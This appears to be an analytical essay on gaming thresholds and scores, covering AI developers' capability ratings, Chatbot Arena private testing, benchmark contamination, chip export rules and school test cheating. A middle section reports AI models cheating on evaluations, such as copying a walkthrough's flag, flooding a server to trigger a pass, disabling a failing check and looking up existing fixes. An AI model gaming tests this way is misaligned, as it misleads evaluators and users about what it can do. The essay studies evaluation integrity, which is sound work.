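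OpenAI could have argued for a rating below Critical by citing GPT-6 Astra's failures on the hardest security challenges. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on challenges involving real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

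In December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provided an outside check. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed before an unrelated technical problem stopped the last one, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Breaking into a well-protected network without human help is close to OpenAI's definition of Critical.

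Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the network had no security team and that a setup error gave the model a head start. These are reasons to be cautious in judging what the model could do to a real company, but they don't suggest that OpenAI was hiding anything. An outside evaluator normally needs the developer's cooperation to test a model with its safeguards off, as AISI did, and a developer that wanted a low score would have had good reason to refuse.

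Neither declaration shows that developers report honestly when doing so would seriously hurt them. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra, so the rating hurt the company less than a ban would have, and a reputation for danger can also be good advertising. We also see only the crossings that developers declare. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon lists its two thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. That may well be correct, but a sandbagging developer would report the same thing.

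### Staying under a limit

There is much better evidence on how people respond to limits that are easy to count. In France, many labour laws, including a duty to set up a works council, begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found unusually many just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50.

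They estimated that these laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 workers, that is a little more than one extra salary, so hiring the fiftieth person costs about as much as hiring two. This fairly modest burden was enough to keep many firms small. Their main estimate of the total cost to the economy, which accounts for French wages being slow to fall, is 3.4% of GDP. If wages could adjust freely, they estimate the cost would be 1.3%.

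Their headcounts came from tax records. A firm can stay under 50 workers on record by not hiring or by reporting fewer workers than it has, much as an AI developer can stay under a threshold by changing its model or by lowering only the score. So although the bunching is good evidence that firms respond to the limit, it may overstate how many actually stay small.

Computer chips are a closer comparison. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule covered Nvidia's A100. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its more powerful H100.

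A year later, the government dropped the connection speed from the rule and restricted both new chips based on their processing power. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's calculating speed but more and faster memory. It was therefore poor for training models but quite good at running them. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to export that chip too.

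Nvidia sold the chips openly and they met the rules of the time, so it didn't have to deceive anyone. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned in December 2023 that she would restrict any chip redesigned around a particular cut-off "the very next day". In practice, the government took a year to restrict the A800 and more than a year to restrict the H20. The redesigns reduced what Chinese buyers could get, but by less than the government wanted. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips to train V3, a model released in December 2024 that competed with leading American ones.

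DeepSeek's V3 also shows how a capable model can fall below a limit on training compute. It uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate from these figures is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. There is no sign that DeepSeek chose this size because of the EU. It had other strong reasons to save computing power, and an efficient developer can fall below a compute threshold without trying to.

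The leading developers haven't stayed under the EU threshold. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed were above it. Staying below would make a company's models far too weak to compete for the top of the market. A developer whose planned model is only just above the threshold has more reason to avoid it. If it planned to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, it could stop at 16 trillion and avoid the extra duties by giving up about 6% of its training data.

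No developer has publicly admitted to doing this, and bunching would be hard to see because many AI developers don't disclose how much computing power they used. French firms, by contrast, report a whole number of employees, and Nvidia publishes its chips' specifications. Outside estimates of computing power can easily be off by a factor of two, so a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 could really be at 4 × 10^24 or 1.6 × 10^25.

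## Overclaiming and benchmark gaming under thresholds that reward

If a score of 60 wins Harrow a contract, its honest 58 is two points short. Harrow could spend the next few months making its model better at hacking, or it could raise the score in one of these ways:

| Method | What Harrow might do | When it is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test items | Put the 100 tasks and their answers in the training data | If Harrow knows about it and doesn't tell the buyer |
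| Training narrowly for the type of task | Train on thousands of similar puzzles | If Harrow presents the gain as general hacking skill |
| Submitting the best of many private versions | Test 27 versions and report the top score | If Harrow hides the number of tries |
| Testing a version other than the one sold | Enter a specially tuned version | If the buyer doesn't know |
| Choosing favourable settings or comparisons | Give its own model more tokens than its rivals' models | If Harrow leaves out the settings |
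| Exploiting the grader | Let the model trigger a "pass" without solving the task | If Harrow trains for this, or notices it and says nothing |
| Influencing what the benchmark measures | Persuade the organisers to add tasks its model is good at | If Harrow hides its role or its reasons |

A buyer treats a score as a forecast of how well the product will do similar work. Harrow is dishonest if it lets the buyer rely on a forecast it knows is wrong. So nearly every method has an honest version, and often the only difference is that Harrow discloses what it did.

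### One version for the leaderboard, another for the public

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks chatbots. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, turns the votes into scores. A model that leads another by *D* points should win this share of their contests:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points about 53%.

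In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The LMArena leaderboard listed a different version, which Meta had customised to appeal to voters. Meta's announcement credited the leaderboard score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted both statements on his blog.

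LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. The Decoder (2025) found that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. According to AiNews, the ordinary version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

Meta hadn't clearly broken a rule. As heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, LMArena didn't specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put the word "Experimental" in the model's name. But Meta didn't say that the result didn't apply to the downloadable model. Although the votes were real and the announcement was literally accurate, it was still overclaiming, because many readers would have taken 1417 as Maverick's score.

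### The best of 27 versions

Meta had also tested many versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 of them on the main leaderboard shortly before the Llama 4 release, and 10 private Google versions between January and March. The paper's wider audit covered 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers.

Private testing can raise a score even if none of the versions is better than the others. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that their scores differ only by luck, following a bell curve. Let *z* be the number of standard deviations above the mean, *φ*(*z*) the height of the curve at that point, and *Φ*(*z*) the share of the curve below it. The best of the 27 is at *z* if one version scores *z* and the other 26 score less, so its average position is

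27 × ∫ *z* · *φ*(*z*) · *Φ*(*z*)^26 d*z* ≈ 2.0

The top score is therefore about two standard deviations too high on average. The standard deviation on Harrow's 100-task test is about 5 points, so reporting the best of 27 equally good versions would raise a score of 58 to about 68.

Singh and colleagues tested how much chance affects Chatbot Arena scores by secretly entering the same model twice. It scored 1052 under one name and 1069 under the other, with four other models ranked in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. The highest-scoring of 27 identical models would then gain about 20 points by chance, enough to pass several rivals.

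LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The highest of 50 scores is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so an 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points and a gain of about 10 points for the best of 27. This is half the other estimate, possibly because more votes reduce the effect of chance on scores.

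Both estimates are far below the most striking number in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions. The paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions elsewhere. LMArena correctly objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among the versions, and a gain of 50 from 20 requires about 27.

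Real versions do differ in quality, though. When Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, they scored 1097 and 1059, a wider gap than luck alone would usually produce. Suppose true quality varies among 27 versions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck varies with a standard deviation of 10. The combined standard deviation is about 22, so the winner scores about 45 points above average, of which about 36 are real and 9 are luck.

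This supports LMArena's main defence, that private testing helps developers find their best model. LMArena also says that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases, and that the luck disappears as new votes come in. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived.

Fresh votes remove the luck, but they arrive after the launch, when journalists and customers may already have seen the score. Willison also objected that a company able to try dozens of versions and publish only the winner has a strong incentive to game the ranking, and that the public never learns how the other versions scored.

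The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena replies that any developer could, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. LMArena says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. However, some of these were vision models, and Singh and colleagues describe Cohere's four private entries on the main leaderboard as part of their experiments.

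### Practising for the test

Companies with models on Chatbot Arena can also see users' prompts and can train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. In January 2025, users repeated 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts word for word.

To find out how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult arena prompts, and also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

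| Share of arena data in training | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while general knowledge stayed flat or fell slightly. LMArena points out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would have liked them better. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment still shows that narrow training can raise one score without raising another, which matters if a buyer treats the first as a measure of general ability.

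A developer can also train on the test without meaning to. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. The model has to fix each bug, and the benchmark checks the fix by running tests that the project's own programmers wrote. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, and developers came to report scores on it regularly when announcing new models.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two problems, one of which is flawed tasks. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Often the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned. In one case, a correct repair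 would fail unless it named a function "get_annotation".

The other problem was that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact task wording for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a task's ID number.

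Together, these problems make the benchmark partly a test of memory, since a model that works out its own repair has to guess the name used in the original. If honest work can't solve any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so further gains would have depended more and more on what the model had seen in training.

None of this shows that a developer cheated, because the repairs are in public code that many companies use for training, and removing every copy is difficult. Still, a company that gains from a high score has little reason to look hard for leaks. OpenAI did look, and reported that its own model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

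OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete repairs pass.

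### Favourable settings

Scores can also change because of test settings that seem too minor to mention in an announcement. *Benchmarks as Software* examines Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. Switching one OpenAI model from OpenAI's Codex scaffold to another, Terminus 2, lowered its score by up to 29.9 percentage points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the low score reflected the time limit more than the model's ability.

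Developers have also left out benchmark tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489. Epoch itself leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers, and many of the companies' omissions probably had similar causes. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks but would fail the other 23 would score just under 72% on all 500. The effect seems to be much smaller in practice, as Epoch calculated that leaving out its 16 tasks would change one model's score by only 0.1 points.

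Even evaluators with nothing to sell can use different settings without knowing it. CAISI, the US testing centre, reports in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, and CAISI discovered the difference by reading other evaluators' transcripts.

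### Cheating that the developer didn't intend

A model with internet access can look up the answer. In late 2025 CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for this kind of behaviour, and staff checked the successful cases. Hamin and Edelman, who introduced the results, define cheating as solving a task in a way that undermines what the test is meant to measure. They distinguish finding the solution somewhere from fooling the grader.

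On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5 downloaded an online walkthrough, searched the text for something that looked like a flag and submitted it. On CVE-Bench, a model has to exploit a particular security flaw to produce a set result, such as making a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding, and the grader counted that as a success.

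On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the software fail. According to CAISI, it disabled the check.

Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the CVE-Bench records and at least about 0.3% of the records on each of the other two benchmarks. CVE-Bench had only 15 tasks, and several models found loopholes in a few of them. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model tried to guess a flag at least once on Cybench, and none of the guesses worked.

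A more recent audit, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, found far more cheating. Jain had an AI system review 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of its successes, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. When Jain's team hid the software's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

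Opus looked up the answers to roughly 55% of the tasks but lost only 14 points when it couldn't, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks on its own. Counting the cases of cheating therefore greatly exaggerates their effect on the score.

Jain works for Cursor, which sells a rival coding model, Composer 2.5, and this is a reason for some caution. But Composer did worse than Opus in the same comparison, falling from 74.7% to 54.0%.

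None of these cases includes evidence that a developer told its model to cheat. The behaviour may come from training that rewards a model for passing tests, regardless of how it passes them. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, describes an experiment in which researchers made versions of common benchmarks that models could solve only by cheating. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

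The organisers of Terminal-Bench give an attempt a score of zero if the model exploits a loophole, but they remove the whole submission if the people submitting the model cheat. This seems right, since a developer shouldn't lose all its results because of one strange attempt that it never saw. But both kinds of cheating make a buyer's forecast of the model's performance equally wrong, so the score needs correcting whoever is to blame.

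A developer can also benefit from unintended cheating by not looking for it. Suppose Harrow's model scores 61, and three of its successes came from loopholes. If 61 wins a contract, nobody at Harrow has much reason to read the transcripts. If 61 delays the release, someone will read them closely, find the three loopholes and argue for a score of 58. Both reports could be sincere, but Harrow would correct only the errors that hurt it.

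### Influencing what the benchmark measures

A developer can also try to change the test before anyone takes it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, include this in an economic model of how benchmarks lose their value. They describe a score *s* as

*s* = *q* + *ξ* + *ε*/*B*

Here *q* is the model's true quality and *ξ* is a systematic error, which may come from leaked answers or training for the test. The last term is random error *ε* divided by *B*, the benchmark's validity. Validity falls as models master the easier tasks, because a task that every model solves doesn't show any difference between them.

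A firm in their model can spend money on real quality (*e*), on tuning for the benchmark (*g*) or on influencing its design (*l*). In slightly simplified notation, its profit is

*R*(*s*) − *C*(*e*, *g*) − *κ*(*l*)

where *R* is the reward for the score, *C* the cost of quality and tuning, and *κ* the cost of influence. Spending on influence raises the weight of a task that suits the firm by *λ*·*l*, where *λ* measures how easily outsiders can sway the organisers. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the incentive to influence a benchmark grows with the reward for a higher score and with *λ*.

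The influence need not involve openly changing any weights. They think firms are more likely to affect which tasks a benchmark includes and when it drops old ones. Suppose Harrow's test has 50 website attacks, of which its model solves 80%, and 50 reverse-engineering tasks, of which it solves 36%, for an honest score of 58. If Harrow persuades the organisers to replace five of the reverse-engineering tasks with website attacks, its expected score rises to just over 60, giving it a better than even chance of winning the contract.

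Harrow may even believe its argument, since website attacks could well be more common in practice. This makes influence very hard to police, because an outsider would have to decide whether the new mix of tasks is worse, not just whether it suits Harrow.

The result is plausible but theoretical. The equations don't show how the new weights affect the firm's own score, so the conclusion depends on the reasonable assumption that putting more weight on a firm's best tasks raises its score. The paper's data cover what experts earn for evaluation work. They support its argument that difficult test questions are expensive to write, but they don't measure how often firms influence benchmarks.

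OpenAI's withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified shows why real cases are hard to judge. OpenAI competes with the other companies scored on the benchmark, so it had an interest in which benchmark the industry used. But it also published examples of the flawed tasks and evidence against its own model, so others can check whether its reasons were good.

### Whether training for a test builds real ability

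Developers can reply that working towards a test is how models improve. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* by Truong, Wang and colleagues argues for keeping test questions private, but credits public benchmarks with giving researchers shared goals and fuelling rapid progress. If a hacking test contains realistic tasks and Harrow trains its model on thousands of similar ones, the model may actually get better at hacking.

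Jain's figures give a rough idea of how much of a gain can be real. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, rose by 14.8 points under ordinary conditions and by 6.0 points with the history hidden and internet access restricted. About 40% of the apparent progress therefore remained when the models couldn't easily look up the answers, so the headline figure overstated an improvement that was still substantial.

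The defence is weaker when the test covers only a small part of what the buyer wants. Truong and colleagues cite a check in which GPT-4 solved all 10 older programming problems from a contest website but none of 10 recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older ones. A gain that disappears on new problems of the same kind has little use.

Llama 4's friendly, heavily formatted answers are harder to classify. A company that wants a chatbot people enjoy using might consider them a real improvement, if it could buy that version, but the friendly tone and emoticons wouldn't help one that wants accurate legal summaries.

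### From leaderboards to secure government tests

No government contract depended on winning Chatbot Arena. Most of these developers were competing for prestige, which brings customers and investors. Their cases show what can happen when a high score has commercial value, but not how often it would happen on a test that a government writes, keeps secret and runs itself.

Contract thresholds also create different incentives from leaderboards. A leaderboard rewards rank, so a developer that has just reached first place still has a reason to raise its score before a rival overtakes it. A contract threshold rewards only reaching it, so it puts pressure mainly on developers just short of it.

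Keeping test questions secret would stop some methods of gaming. Truong and colleagues describe how NIST's face recognition test used images that no supplier had seen and ran every supplier's software in the same environment. A language model is harder to test this way if it runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send the questions there and the developer can record them. A government could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, if the developer agreed to hand it over.

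A secure test with a single official attempt would also prevent Harrow from submitting 27 versions and keeping the best result. Harrow could still try all 27 on its own imitation of the test and submit the one that scored highest. But the official score would be a new measurement, without the two standard deviations of luck, so any remaining advantage would come from real differences between the versions.

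Keeping a benchmark secret does much less to stop a model that cheats by itself. The highest rate of successful cheating that CAISI found was on a version of CVE-Bench it hadn't made public. The models found the loopholes during the test, so they didn't need to know the tasks in advance.

A private test may still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer simulation of developers, customers and regulators to compare public benchmarks with private ones. In the simulation, keeping the test private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis to test, since the simulated companies follow simplified rules or use language models to make decisions.

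A developer can still enter a specially tuned version, unless the buyer checks that the model it received is the one the government tested. Influence over the choice of tasks may also be harder to notice on a secret test. When the organisers of a public benchmark add five website attacks, Harrow's rivals can see them and complain, but they might never find out about the same change to a classified benchmark.

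## What school testing shows about rewards and penalties

Researchers have measured gaming more thoroughly in American schools than almost anywhere else. Thousands of classrooms in a big city take the same test, and the cut-offs for passing a student or punishing a school are public, so researchers know where to look for scores bunching. *Rotten Apples*, by Jacob and Levitt, used more than 40,000 sets of classroom results from 1993 to 2000 to estimate how often Chicago teachers cheated. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, by comparison, covered 243 AI models.

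A second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), also provides a check on state test scores. The US government gives it to a sample of students in each state, and no teacher gets a bonus or loses a job over the results. If a state's scores on its own test rise sharply while its NAEP scores stay flat, its students have probably learned less than the state's scores suggest.

However, schools nearly always want higher scores, even when the consequence is a penalty. A school that might close because of low scores is in the same position as the medical AI developer that must pay a doctor if its model scores under 90%. Most research on school penalties is therefore about exaggeration and can't show directly how a developer would respond to a restriction on models that score high.

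### Campbell's law

In the 1970s the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more its use will tend to damage the very activity that it was supposed to track.

In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, contractors who taught undereducated children earned more if the children's test scores rose. They taught the children the answers to questions on the final test, and defended this by saying that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

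Pressure to solve a larger share of crimes damaged the process itself in some police departments. It led to deals in which a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. One researcher believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed. These false confessions made the crime figures wrong and the sentences unjust.

Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. His law doesn't predict how large the distortion will be, and it doesn't distinguish rewards from penalties.

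### Gains that a second test didn't show

Kentucky introduced a new state test called KIRIS in the early 1990s. Schools whose scores rose enough earned reward money. If scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise, a school faced sanctions that could include a state takeover, according to *Kentucky's Assessment Program* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing.

In RAND's 1998 report *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz and Barron examined how much of the rise in scores was real. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, but did not rise at all on NAEP. In mathematics, gains on KIRIS were around four times as large as gains on NAEP.

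Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, found that Kentucky's teachers gave much more credit for their schools' first gains to test preparation and familiarity than to better knowledge or skills. Teachers might instead have improved at teaching what KIRIS covered, since two tests of the same subject can cover different material, but the state had modelled KIRIS partly on NAEP.

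Kentucky's reading scores on NAEP did rise later, between 1994 and 1998. Critics wondered whether the rise came from excluding more students with disabilities from NAEP. Hoff (1999) reports in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that a researcher compared the excluded students with similar students who had taken the state's test and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. So Kentucky's students did eventually read better, but KIRIS had reported a large improvement years before NAEP showed one.

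By 1998, people were less confident about attaching money to scores on KIRIS, Kentucky's school test. Reviewers wrote in a draft report that they would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without a change that would delay teachers' rewards by at least two years, Education Week (1998) reported. A computer error had also lowered some schools' scores. Kentucky paid rewards to more schools after correcting the error, and it ended its contract with Advanced Systems, which had helped develop the test, according to FairTest.

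In Texas, the share of students passing the eighth-grade mathematics test rose even more sharply, from about 58% to 91% over six years, according to Deming, Cohodes and colleagues in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*. RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* compared progress on the state's test with progress on NAEP. It found that Black and Hispanic students were quickly catching up with white students on the state's test, but on NAEP the gap was wide and growing slightly.

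### Cheating in Chicago

Unlike teaching narrowly to a test, changing students' answers is illegal. Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs that a Chicago teacher or administrator had changed answers. One was a jump in a class's scores followed by little or no progress the next year. The other was an unusual pattern of answers, such as many students in a weak class giving identical correct answers to the hardest questions.

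Either sign can have an innocent cause, but in honest classrooms the two signs are almost unrelated. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted how many more classrooms had both signs than they would expect without cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year.

The true rate of cheating was probably higher. When the researchers altered real answer sheets to test their detection method, it caught only 4% of simulated cases in which a teacher corrected three answers in a row for a quarter of the class. It caught less than 60% when the teacher corrected six answers for half the class.

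In spring 2002 the school system let them check their method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under conditions that prevented cheating. The table shows how much reading scores had risen since the previous spring, both on the original test and on the retest a few weeks later. Across Chicago, scores on the original test rose by an average of 14.3 points.

| Classrooms | Gain on the original test | Gain on the retest |
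|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Weak teaching and suspicious answers | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The classrooms most likely to have cheated lost more than half of their gains, while those with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. This is strong evidence that the method could tell cheating from good teaching, at least in extreme cases.

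In 1996, Chicago began putting a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its students met national norms in reading. It also began making students repeat certain grades if they scored too low. In classes whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below average, one of these policies raised the rate of detected cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the other by 0.65. These were large increases relative to the average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

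Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Those who supervised their own students' tests were about 50% more likely to cheat. Mixed-grade classrooms were 65% less likely to have a cheating teacher, probably because each grade took a different test with different answers. These patterns fit the earlier inequality, in which manipulation becomes more likely as the value of being on the favourable side (*B*) rises and the difficulty of moving the score (*c*) falls.

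### Teachers who had little to gain

New York teachers raised students' scores despite having little to gain themselves. Andrews (2016) reports that students taking the Regents exams were 5 times as likely to score 65, the minimum passing score, as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Sallee and Slemrod found the same kind of bunching in fuel economy ratings, but it was far less extreme.

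Dee and colleagues found that the manipulation was unrelated to the penalties schools faced or to bonus schemes for teachers. Teachers seem to have wanted to spare their students the consequences of narrowly failing.

The practice was common, but its extent varied between schools. At the 10th percentile of schools, teachers inflated 24% of the scores just short of a cut-off, compared with almost 60% at the 90th percentile.

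An inflated score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 points less likely to take advanced courses. Inflation therefore helped students who might otherwise have dropped out, but it may have hurt stronger students who needed to learn the basic material properly.

These findings complicate Campbell's law. The student's future depended on the score, but the teacher who changed it got no bonus. An employee who grades a colleague's AI model might be similarly generous without expecting anything in return.

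### Students near the pass mark, and students left out

Schools can also change which students they focus on. If a school gets credit only for the number of students who score at least 60, it gets credit for raising one student's score from 57 to 60 but not for raising another's from 30 to 45.

*Left Behind by Design* (Neal and Schanzenbach, 2010) compared the scores of Chicago fifth graders after new accountability rules took effect with the scores of similar students before the change. It made this comparison for both the city's 1996 reforms and No Child Left Behind, the federal law that introduced similar rules nationally in 2002.

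Reading and mathematics scores rose for students in the middle of the range but not for the weakest, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. The students who improved may well have learned more, so this isn't necessarily benchmark gaming. But the cut-off influenced which students got the teachers' attention, and an average score would have hidden that.

A school can also raise its pass rate by keeping weak students out of the calculation. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering toward Accolades*, studied Texas in the 1990s, where students in special education didn't count towards a school's rating. They compared changes in exemptions across groups of students within the same school, because exempting a student could improve the rating only if the student belonged to certain groups. They found a moderate amount of strategic exemption.

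### A penalty and a reward in the same system

Texas is an unusually useful example because its schools had both a bad rating to avoid and a good one to earn. The state rated each high school by its lowest pass rate in any subject, whether among all students or within one of the larger student groups, such as Hispanic students. In 1995 a school needed a pass rate of at least 25% to avoid being rated "Low-Performing", and this minimum rose by 5 percentage points a year to 50% in 2000. A Low-Performing school had to undergo an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure. A much higher pass rate earned a school the rating "Recognized".

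Deming and colleagues compared students who attended the same school in different years. In some years the school was at risk of a Low-Performing rating or had a chance of a Recognized one, and in others its rating was safe. The researchers then followed the students into adulthood. Earnings at 25 are a better check than another test because a school can't easily fake them.

The table shows the estimated effects on students who had failed an eighth-grade exam. All effects are relative to years when the school's rating was safe.

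| Outcome | School at risk of a Low-Performing rating | School with a chance of becoming Recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the tenth-grade mathematics exam on time | Up 4.7 percentage points | No clear change |
| Ever attending a four-year college | Up 1.9 points | Down 1.8 points |
| Annual earnings at age 25 | Up $298 | Down $748 |
| New placement in special education | Down 0.3 points | Up 2.4 points |

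Schools threatened with a penalty apparently responded by teaching weak students more, while schools that could earn a reward responded by excluding them. About 2% of students normally entered special education between eighth and tenth grade, so an increase of 2.4 percentage points more than doubled the rate for these students. They no longer had to pass the exam to graduate, and they completed fewer mathematics courses.

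Deming and colleagues argue that the two groups of schools responded differently because each took "the path of least resistance", not because penalties improve teaching and rewards encourage gaming. Schools at risk of the bad rating had an average of 212 students in a year group, many of them struggling, while schools close to the good rating had an average of 114, most of them already passing.

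If 95 of 212 students pass and the school needs a 50% pass rate, it would have to exempt 22 of the students who fail. If 88 of 114 students pass and the school needs 80%, exempting four is enough. A principal can probably find reasons to exempt four students, but exempting 22 would be much harder to explain.

The stakes at the two thresholds may also have differed, since losing a job is probably worse for a teacher than missing an honour. Texas therefore provides good evidence that schools near different thresholds respond differently, but doesn't isolate the effect of calling one a penalty and the other a reward.

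The results also qualify the earlier calculation, in which a fixed expected penalty led Harrow to close small gaps by improving its model and only larger ones by faking the score. In Texas, it was the small gaps that schools closed by gaming. Special education exemptions were legal and granting a few attracted little attention, so schools didn't face a fixed penalty. Whether a developer near a threshold improves its model or games the test may depend on how well it can hide a small manipulation.

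### Holding back to keep next year's target low

Schools sometimes have a reason to score lower. The *ratchet effect* occurs when a good result raises the next target, so people hold back to keep it within reach.

Suppose a school earns a bonus each year if its students average at least 5 points more than they did the year before. Last year they averaged 50. With full effort, the school could raise the average to 60 this year, but no higher than 63 next year. If it reaches 60, it earns this year's bonus but needs 65 next year and misses that bonus. If it stops at 58, it needs only 63 next year and can earn both.

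*The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* (Macartney, 2016) found evidence of this in North Carolina. The state paid teachers up to $1,500 each if their school's students made enough progress, and based the targets on the students' earlier scores. High scores in fifth grade therefore raised the target for sixth grade. Schools that continued to eighth grade had to meet that higher target themselves, while schools that ended at fifth grade passed it on to another school.

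Schools that kept their students should therefore have held down performance more in fifth grade. Macartney compared the two kinds of school across grades and before and after the scheme began, and found that they did. Most of the difference came from reduced effort, and a smaller part came from moving teachers between grades.

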